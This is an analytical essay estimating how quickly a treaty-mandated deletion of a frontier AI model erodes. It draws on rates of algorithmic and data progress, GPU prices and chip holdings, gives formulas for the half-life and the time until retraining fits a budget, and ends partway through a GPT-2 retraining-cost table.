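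Recent estimates include some of the benefits of post-training but usually leave out the compute it took, because developers rarely reveal that figure. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models gained about as much on GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. An analyst who counts that gain but omits the post-training compute will overestimate the rate of progress. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% of the pre-training compute for most of the models he analyzed, but names Grok 4 as an exception. A state that had to retrain a model of that kind would need compute for both stages. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so they take more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

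Developers can also tune a model to the tests, so a newer model trained with less compute may match an older one on a benchmark without matching it on the tasks that matter for a treaty. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of high rates, because some of a model's skill carries over to other tasks.

The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more technical objection to the statistical studies. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Some are much better than others, which can distort the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the analyst will credit compute with some of what the algorithms achieved, so k comes out too high and progress over time looks too slow. If the laboratories with the most compute waste it, k comes out too low and progress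 looks too fast. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated.

If a developer trained the deleted model wastefully, a state could quickly match it with much less compute by using a competitor's methods. There is less room for such a saving if the model came from one of the most efficient laboratories. An analyst should therefore compare the deleted model's training compute with that of similar models at the time, and treat any excess as a one-off saving for whoever retrains it.

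Most of the broad estimates say that the required training compute falls by a factor of 3 to 20 per year. A simple comparison by Epoch AI gives a lower but overlapping range of 2 to 5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, yet scores far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers the yearly factor from this improvement and the relation between compute and MMLU scores among older GPT models.

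### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers measured these rates under conditions that a treaty would change, so it matters what caused the decline in required compute. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but Ho sees no differences in the models' design that could easily account for such a large gain.

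In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment. They replaced the components of a small, modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the savings should have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A developer who multiplies published improvements together is therefore likely to overestimate their combined effect.

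To see how the savings changed with the size of the training run, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million on the same web text. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, was standard before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. Excluding the part that no model can remove, the error fell roughly as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the training compute. The gap between the designs therefore widens as training runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

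To gauge the effect on large models, they extended both lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute required at that size by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a correction made in 2022, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Developers had been using too much of their compute on larger models and too little on more data, a mistake that wastes more compute in larger runs. All the other improvements they included contribute a factor of about 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

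The paper extrapolates to more than 60,000 times the training compute of its largest Transformer, which took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token. If the true difference between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, reports an extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP and a total of over 20,000. The revised total is lower, which is a further sign of how sensitive the result is, although the two innovations dominate in both versions.

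For a deleted model, the choice of baseline matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of improving Transformers appears to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers. This is because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow, even if nobody improves the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, uses this to explain away much of the historical factor of 3. Its author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, probably total less than a factor of 10.

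Any frontier model that a treaty deletes will already be a Transformer with a sensible balance of size and data, so whoever retrains it can't save compute by making either change again. The history from 2012 to 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute future retraining will take, even if the factor of 3 is correct for that period. This objection is much weaker against Scher's estimate. He compared recent Transformers with one another, so something else must have reduced the compute they needed.

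The savings from newer methods may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with cutting compute by a constant factor of about 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving grew with compute. Forethought also thinks trial-and-error training probably works better in larger models, because a model must sometimes succeed for training to reinforce its successes. Neither point is settled, and no one has measured how the benefit of trial-and-error training changes with compute as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

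### Gains from better data

Another explanation is that the algorithms changed less than the data. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to using the term "algorithmic progress" for every gain that extra compute can't explain. As developers moved from raw web text to processed and synthetic material, their models trained on more useful text and needed less compute to learn the same thing.

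Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effects of model recipes and training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the required training compute by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year), well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two factors.

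These models were tiny, and data quality may matter less in large ones. Useless text does more harm to a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Most of the collections in the experiment also came from the same archive of web pages, which developers can refine only to a limited extent. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and material that experts are paid to write.

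Gundlach reads the evidence differently. He accepts that data add to his factor of 1.6 and puts the combined rate at about 2.2 per year. But he suspects that much of the apparent gain came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and could have saved compute by using a larger collection of similar quality. He finds the data explanation more plausible for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics. That exception matters for a treaty because the capabilities a treaty covers are likely to be specialised too.

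Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explain this more easily than gains from scale do. He thinks both causes matter and that neither fully accounts for the measured rates.

### What would continue under a training cap

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. This would slow the gains that depend on scale, because developers could no longer get the larger benefits that existing methods bring in larger runs, and would find it harder to discover methods that help only in such runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Forethought infers that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

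Forethought illustrates the difference with figures from the earlier version of the paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 13-month figure comes from spreading a 155-fold gain over eight years. Gundlach, the paper's lead author, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a factor of only 1.58 per year. Most of the gain came from the Transformer, so the rate would be even lower for anyone who already has Transformers.

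A cap may only postpone some of these gains. Once a state withdraws and starts training above the limit, methods that looked unremarkable in small runs may prove very useful. Forethought expects larger runs to make such improvements easier to recognise. The state would still need time and compute to find them, so they would help its first attempt less than later ones.

A cap would probably slow gains from data much less. Every run in the data experiment was at least 100,000 times smaller than the draft treaty allows, and engineers could keep collecting, cleaning and testing text in the same way. The main constraint would be money, since companies that can't sell frontier models have less reason to pay for expert data.

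How much compute distillation saves depends on which models remain after deletion. Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so his rates already include much of this saving. An analyst who took his factor of 20 and then divided the retraining compute by another 6 because a good teacher model remained would count much of the saving twice.

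The measured rates may also overstate how fast the required compute falls after a deletion, because they come from a period when the model to be matched could usually still be queried. After a deletion, the state has only saved outputs and weaker models. Epoch AI explains that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, reduces the compute needed to reach a level some model has already attained, but doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities with the same compute. The usual accounts also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If no strong teacher survives, somebody has to spend that compute again.

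Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Their factor of 6 therefore probably includes some of the reduction in compute from distillation, though it should include less than Scher's estimates do. Distillation can reduce the required compute every year only if the teacher models keep improving. Under a treaty that stops new frontier models, it would be closer to a one-time reduction.

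Analysts can make a similar mistake with gains from better use of hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold per year. The sceptical essay suggests that his figure may include work that only keeps larger clusters running efficiently or adapts training to new chips. An analyst who accounts separately for cheaper and faster chips should leave such gains out of catch-up progress.

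### AI systems that do the research

All these rates would rise if AI systems took over much of the research. Ho describes the standard way to analyse this, which is to estimate how much efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the returns are 1. When returns are above 1, each improvement in AI speeds up the next enough to keep progress accelerating, while below 1 the acceleration fades out. Published estimates include values above and below 1.

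Ho sees two errors in them, with opposite effects. They assume that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 per year, and using his factor of 10 instead would raise the returns several-fold. But they also attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he used to, because compute would limit it. If AI research becomes automated, he still sees about a 15% chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year.

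Improvements in data may be easier to automate. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has said that much of this work consists of training small models on different text and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do by themselves. A cap on the largest runs would do little to prevent these small experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for new data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

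Direct evidence that automated research affects catch-up progress is weaker. The growing share of difficult code that Codex users merge suggests that AI makes engineers more productive, but it doesn't show how much less compute the next model will need. Gundlach notes that progress in the speedrun has recently become faster, but doesn't attribute this to AI. Scher's data end in September 2025, so they can't reflect later changes. Automated research is therefore a good reason to take high rates seriously, but not yet to raise the central rate.

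### A low, a central and a high rate

A reasonable low rate is for the required compute to fall by a factor of 2 per year. This is close to Gundlach's 2.2 for algorithms and data together, and is the lower end of the 80% intervals in both Ho and Scher. It suits an agreement that effectively caps training in all the relevant states and leaves no strong model to serve as a teacher.

Ho's guess of 10 and the factor of 8.6 from Scher's longest well-founded line are good starting points for the central rate. Both describe a world without a treaty, in which developers could learn from the models they were trying to match, and both are probably inflated somewhat by tuning to benchmarks. A factor of 6 allows for these effects. It also agrees with the main result of Ho and colleagues, who left out the distilled models they could identify. The size of the adjustment is a judgement, and there is little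 evidence against 5 or 8.

The high rate is Scher's forecast of 20, which is more plausible if large training runs continue outside the treaty, if the treaty concerns only a few narrow capabilities, or if AI systems speed up research. Even higher rates are possible, since Ho's interval extends to 50 and Scher's to 200, but the steepest measured declines come from lines that cover only a few months.

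The central and high rates already include some or all of the saving from distillation, so an analyst who uses them should not subtract it again. An analyst who uses the low rate can subtract it once if a good teacher model survives. All three rates are less reliable for a withdrawal after five years than after one, because even the line for 20 points covers little more than two years.

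## Whether compute and the other inputs get cheaper

Catch-up progress determines how many operations a state needs to retrain a deleted model, and the price of compute determines what it pays for them. New chips deliver more operations per dollar than old ones, but renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about 40% more in April 2026 than six months earlier. Many people nevertheless assume that the price of compute falls every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars*, published that same month, describes compute costs as plummeting and attributes the industry's rising bills to even faster growth in use.

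### What a dollar of new hardware buys

Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's older estimate for leading AI chips is also 30% a year. It used the launch price of a complete eight-chip server, divided by eight and adjusted for inflation.

The recent trend is steeper. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips that manufacturers sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The figure somewhat overstates what outside buyers get for their money, because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's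 own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, a price outside buyers could not get.

A buyer who sticks to the same chip gains little from this. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, but a state that has just left a treaty may not be able to buy it. Chinese buyers already face this problem because of American export controls. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, cites the Financial Times as saying that a system built on Nvidia's B300 cost about $600,000 on the international market and 18.5 million yuan in China. At the report's exchange rate, the Chinese price was more than four and a half times as high.

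One source of past gains, the use of shorter numbers, is also nearly exhausted. Chips run about twice as fast when they work with numbers half as long, but according to Epoch AI, AI developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. The long-run factor of 1.3 includes some of this benefit, while the 49% figure mostly excludes it because Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it used.

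### What happened to rental prices

GPU rents fell for several years. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price history for one-year H100 contracts. The ranges below cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | Dollars per chip-hour | Midpoint (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
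| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

Up to October 2025, the midpoint fell by a factor of about 1.25 per year, close to the long-run trend in hardware. By March 2026 it was back at its mid-2024 level. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) bases these figures on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The firm also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in the market, but other evidence is consistent with its figures.

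The public record of one-year contracts stops in April, and later figures measure different things. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in thirty days, while the median advertised price was $3.53. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median posted prices in early November of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. Posted prices leave out negotiated contracts, which make up most of the market, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that rents had not come back down by the autumn. Prices are opaque enough that S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for power and gas, announced daily assessments for four Nvidia chips at the end of 2026.

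Rents for newer chips rose even more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports October 2026 figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which show that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell-generation B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, gives the B300's rental price as $4.55 an hour in late November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 about a month later.

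These increases have removed much of the newer chips' advantage for renters. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 at the precision commonly used in training. In Sarı's November data, it rented for $7.99, about twice as much as the H100. A renter who switched to the B200 would therefore have got only about 10% more operations per dollar, and most of the saving from better hardware went to the chips' owners.

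### Why rents rose

Demand grew faster than manufacturers could add capacity. SemiAnalysis points to the spread of AI agents, which use far more compute than chat, and to image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. AI companies renewed their contracts for old chips, some until 2028, so those chips never came back on the market. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

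Memory was the main constraint on supply. Every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and Epoch AI considers it to have been perhaps the tightest bottleneck in chip production in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this memory's share of component costs for the four largest American chip designers rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to this memory. Ordinary server memory also became scarce. SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two common types in early 2026 at about four and five times their level a year before. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some data centre operators delayed or dropped their plans, which left even fewer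 chips to rent.

Cheaper AI may have added to the pressure. According to IT之家, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress told investors in November that the price of AI output had fallen by nearly 60% since May, which had increased use and therefore demand for chips. Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it profits from a tight market, but Axios gives the same explanation for the industry's growing bills.

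All of this assumes there is no treaty. If an agreement shut down the most capable models, much of the demand from agents could disappear and rents could fall steeply. New restrictions can also raise prices for some buyers while lowering them for others. In November 2026 the United States announced a clampdown on data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports that Asian operators then tried to sell the spare capacity to American customers, which helps explain why the B300's price fell 7%. The same rule made those chips harder for Chinese companies to get at any price.

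### Chips the state already owns

Rental prices don't apply to a state with its own data centres, which has already paid for the chips and can run them for very little by comparison. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Such a site could hold about 480,000 GB300 chips, based on SemiAnalysis' figure of about 24,000 per 50 megawatts, so operating costs come to about 21 cents per chip-hour. That is 3% of what a renter paid for the closely related B300 in late November.

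Chips that a developer already owns still have a market value, since the owner could rent them out instead. A company that wants to maximise its profit should count the lost rent as a cost of retraining. A government that has left a treaty because it believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to decide on that basis. It will care about how many chips it has, whether it can power them, and what other work it would have to interrupt.

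A state that requisitioned OpenAI's chips to retrain a model of modest size would hardly have to interrupt the company's other work. A run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 2,000 H100s for two months, which is roughly 0.1% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. A run with a hundred times the compute would need 200,000 H100s for the same two months, or about 12% of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI's customers would notice that, and foreign governments might too. The state could also requisition chips elsewhere, since Epoch AI believes that most of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories.

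China has fewer chips to spare. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, which implies a stock of around two million. The larger run would use a tenth of that. Not all of these chips can easily work together, because they are spread across separate sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

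Electricity limits the larger run more than the smaller one. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 2,000 chips draw two megawatts and 200,000 draw 200 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A state that has been running those chips on other work already has the power, but one with the chips in storage also needs a grid connection. An analyst can't tell from high cloud rental prices how long getting that connection will take.

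Rental prices can rise even as physical capacity grows. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, roughly the same period in which rental prices rose. A state whose own stock of chips had grown at that rate could have finished a given training run in about 40% of the time, although a renter would have paid more for the same run. A state that cannot buy more chips keeps roughly the same capacity, because old chips remain usable for a long time. Sarı still found Nvidia's V100, a 2017 design, for rent at about a dollar an hour.

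An analyst should therefore make two estimates, one in dollars for a state that must rent or buy chips, and one in chips and months for a state that already has them. The second is also easier to check. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of how their chips have been used, so that inspectors can verify that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

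### Data, training environments and staff

The other inputs don't necessarily get cheaper when compute does. The owner of a newspaper archive will charge what AI companies are willing to pay, whatever an H100 costs. Experts in each task usually have to design the practice environments for trial-and-error training, so the environments' cost depends mostly on wages, though models that are better at programming may reduce the work.

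A state that kept its licensed data and old environments needn't buy them again. The data stays on its disks after the licence expires. A company subject to ordinary courts might have to renew the licence, but a government determined to rebuild a model can ignore it or change the law. The old environments are also still good enough for matching the old model. A state that never had these materials, or that erased them under the treaty, must buy them at the prices of the time and will probably need months to assemble them.

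The only costs that every rebuilder has to pay again are the training run and staff. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies in 2025. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute in nine months. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research and development compute in six months. Staff cost these two Chinese companies between a third and two-fifths as much as research compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute over the year and $2.9 billion on staff and all other remaining costs combined. The staff totals cover every employee, including salespeople, but a state repeating one training run needs only some of the engineers.

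If compute costs keep falling, even a small team's salaries eventually exceed them. Suppose a final run costs $100 million and 100 engineers work on it for half a year, at the $350,000 a year that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists. Their salaries total $17.5 million. If the required compute falls sixfold each year and its price stays the same, the run costs $2.8 million after two years, while the salaries are unchanged. The total falls from $117.5 million to about $20 million, which is less than a sixfold drop, even though the cost of the run falls 36-fold.

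This sets a minimum cost for retraining, but $20 million will not stop a government. The staff's time is a more serious limit. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes, and notes that a developer also needs time to find out what works. A state that kept its training recipe can skip most of that experimentation.

### Yearly factors for the price of compute

For a state that must rent or buy compute, a reasonable low case is no fall in price, a factor of 1.0 per year. One-year H100 contracts cost only about 21% less in April 2026 than in the first half of 2023, a factor of 1.08 per year, and later figures suggest an even smaller decline. Prices may even rise over a single year. The B300's rent rose 58% in the year to late November 2026, so an analyst who expects an early withdrawal should also test a factor of about 0.6. Such a rise is unlikely to continue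 for five years, because high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand production.

The central estimate uses a factor of 1.3, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's hardware series. This rate suits a withdrawal after three or five years, because by then shortages may have eased and a new generation of chips will probably have arrived. It is too high for a state limited to old chips by embargoes.

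The high factor of 1.5 comes from chips sold between 2023 and 2025, and it requires access to the newest ones. A treaty that caused a glut could push prices down faster for a time. Google's TPU v6e, priced at roughly what Google pays for it, offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar. Some of this difference comes from the chips' designs, but much of it is probably Nvidia's profit margin, which would shrink if demand collapsed.

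These factors don't apply to a state that uses only its own chips. Unless it adds hardware, its capacity stays the same, and the training run gets shorter only because catch-up progress reduces the compute required.

Errors in the price of compute affect cost estimates less than errors in the rate of catch-up progress. Over five years, assuming that prices fall by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of staying the same lowers the estimated cost of compute about 7.6-fold, while assuming an annual catch-up rate of 20 instead of 2 lowers it 100,000-fold. Prices matter most when catch-up progress is slow. At a rate of 2, the compute for a given model costs 32 times less after five years if prices stay the same, and about 240 times less if they fall by a factor of 1.5 each year.

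## Calculating how quickly a deletion loses force

One formula combines catch-up progress with the price of compute. Suppose that the compute for an equivalent model would cost C₀ on the day of the deletion. Each year the amount of compute required falls by a factor of a, the rate of catch-up progress, and its price falls by a factor of p. After t years, the compute costs

C(t) = C₀ / (a × p)ᵗ.

The central estimates are 6 for a and 1.3 for p, so their product is 7.8. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.8 million in a year and $1.6 million in two.

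### The half-life and the time to a given budget

The half-life of a deletion, h, is the time in which the cost falls by half, so (a × p)ʰ = 2. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln 2 / ln(a × p).

| Catch-up progress per year | Half-life at constant prices (p = 1) | Half-life if prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 17.7 months | 11.4 months |
| 2 | 12.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.1 months |
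| 6 | 4.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.9 months |

Falling prices shorten the half-life by six months at the slowest catch-up rate and hardly at all at the fastest. Rising prices lengthen it. If p is 0.6, as it was for renters of Nvidia's B300 in the year to November 2026, a catch-up rate of 2 gives a half-life of 3.8 years. At a rate of 1.6, the cost of retraining would rise by about 4% a year, so the deletion would have no half-life while the shortage lasted.

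Often the more useful number is the time until retraining fits a particular budget B. Setting C(t) equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(a × p).

Doubling C₀ adds exactly one half-life to this time, so at the central rates, overestimating the initial cost by a factor of two shifts the predicted date by only four months. The catch-up rate matters more, but it too enters through its logarithm. At constant prices, raising it from 2 to 20 shortens the wait by a factor of 4.3 but lowers the cost after five years by a factor of 100,000. An analyst can therefore be much more confident about when a rebuilder will be able to afford a model than about what the model will cost on a given date.

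Staff and other inputs don't get cheaper with compute, so they belong in a separate term that doesn't shrink. If the rate is likely to change, the analyst can multiply the yearly factors instead of raising one factor to a power. For example, if a treaty let catch-up progress continue at 6-fold a year for one year and then slowed it to 2-fold, the required compute would fall 24-fold in three years instead of 216-fold.

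### A model the size of Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a convenient example because in 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more compute, but their developers haven't published the figures. The estimate for Grok 4 itself depends on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

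At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per H100 used in the DeepSeek-R1 example, the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the midpoint of one-year contract prices in March 2026, the run costs about $820 million.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It based this on what is known about the training of Grok 3 and the likely increase for Grok 4, and it assumed a price of about $2 an hour. If its estimates of total operations and chip-hours are both right, xAI got about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second out of each chip, or 57% of the peak, which would be very efficient. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% for pre-training at the Chinese companies they studied, and much less for trial-and-error training, in which the model spends most of its time writing answers.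 At 25% of peak, the run would take about 560 million chip-hours. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the later dates. The two dollar figures differ by a factor of 1.7, which moves each date by about three months at the central rates.

| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (a = 2, p = 1.0) | $410 million | $100 million | $26 million |
| Central (a = 6, p = 1.3) | $105 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 |
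| High (a = 20, p = 1.5) | $27 million | $30,000 | $34 |

A state with $100 million to spend on compute would have to wait about three years in the low case, one year in the central case and seven months in the high case before it could afford to retrain the model. The later figures in the lower rows are not credible as forecasts, as applying the method to a real price series shows.

### Three owners of chips

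For a state that uses its own chips, p drops out and the calculation gives the length of the run instead. Dividing 347 million chip-hours by the number of chips gives the length, in hours, of a run started on day one. Dividing that by aᵗ gives the length of a run started t years later.

Three hypothetical owners of H100s each have the data and training recipe needed to retrain a deleted model. If retraining starts on the day of the deletion, the original developer, which has kept 100,000 H100s, needs 145 days. That is realistic for a large run, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train one of its models. A state with 5,000 H100s needs 7.9 years, and someone with 16, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, needs almost 2,500 years.

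| Catch-up progress per year | 100,000 chips: length of a run begun after one year | 5,000 chips: years until a one-year run is enough | 16 chips: years until a one-year run is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 90 days | 4.4 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 72 days | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 48 days | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 24 days | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 14 days | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 7 days | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 2 days | 0.5 | 1.9 |

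Deletion barely inconveniences the developer, whatever the rate of catch-up progress. Even if it started retraining on the day of the deletion, it could have its model back in under five months with 100,000 chips. That was the record for a single site in September 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. The largest known data centre, which Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks without any catch-up progress.

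The deletion protects against the state with 5,000 chips for only one to three years at rates between 2 and 6. The holder of 16 chips must wait more than four years even at the central rate. Catch-up progress therefore lets more actors retrain the model over time, while the deletion delays the original developer by a few months at most.

A threshold of one year is somewhat arbitrary, because an owner with too few chips must decide when to begin. Starting on day one with 5,000 chips would be foolish, since someone who waited for better methods would finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best moment to start for developers in general, and their reasoning carries over to a fixed stock of chips. If the run would take L₀ years on day one, a run begun after s years takes L₀/aˢ and ends at

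s + L₀/aˢ.

Waiting delays the start of a retraining run but shortens the run. The run finishes earliest if it starts when it would take 1/ln a years, where a is the catch-up rate. That is 17 months at a catch-up rate of 2, 11 months at 3, 7 months at 6 and 5 months at 10. If the run would already take less time than this on day one, as it would for the developer with 100,000 chips at any rate up to about 12, starting immediately gives the earliest finish.

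The state with 5,000 chips would need 7.9 years if it started training on the day of the deletion with the methods available then. At a rate of 3, it would finish soonest by waiting two years and then training for eleven months, a total of 2.9 years. The total would fall to 2.0 years at a rate of 6 and 1.7 years at a rate of 10.

Owners who can also buy better chips have another reason to wait. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues add that someone who rents a small share of the available chips should wait until close to the deadline and then train very briefly on very many of them. Renting is the difficult case for a treaty because a renter with enough money can get the model quickly without owning a suspicious number of chips, unless the cloud companies check what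 their customers are doing.

These finishing dates assume that the state is in no hurry, but a government that leaves a treaty during a crisis wants the model soon after it withdraws. At the central rate, the state with 5,000 chips would need a 16-month run if it withdrew after one year. If it withdrew after three years, the run would take 13 days. At the low rate, the same runs would take four years and one year, respectively.

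### A check against GPT-2

Retraining costs at several dates are available for one model, GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has repeatedly trained equivalent models and published what he spent. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's account of the original GPT-2 training run, which used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour.

| Date | Training time | Hardware price per hour | Cost |
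|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (original) | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips | $256 | $43,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 24 hours on 8 H100s | $28 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours on 8 H100s | $24 | $48 |

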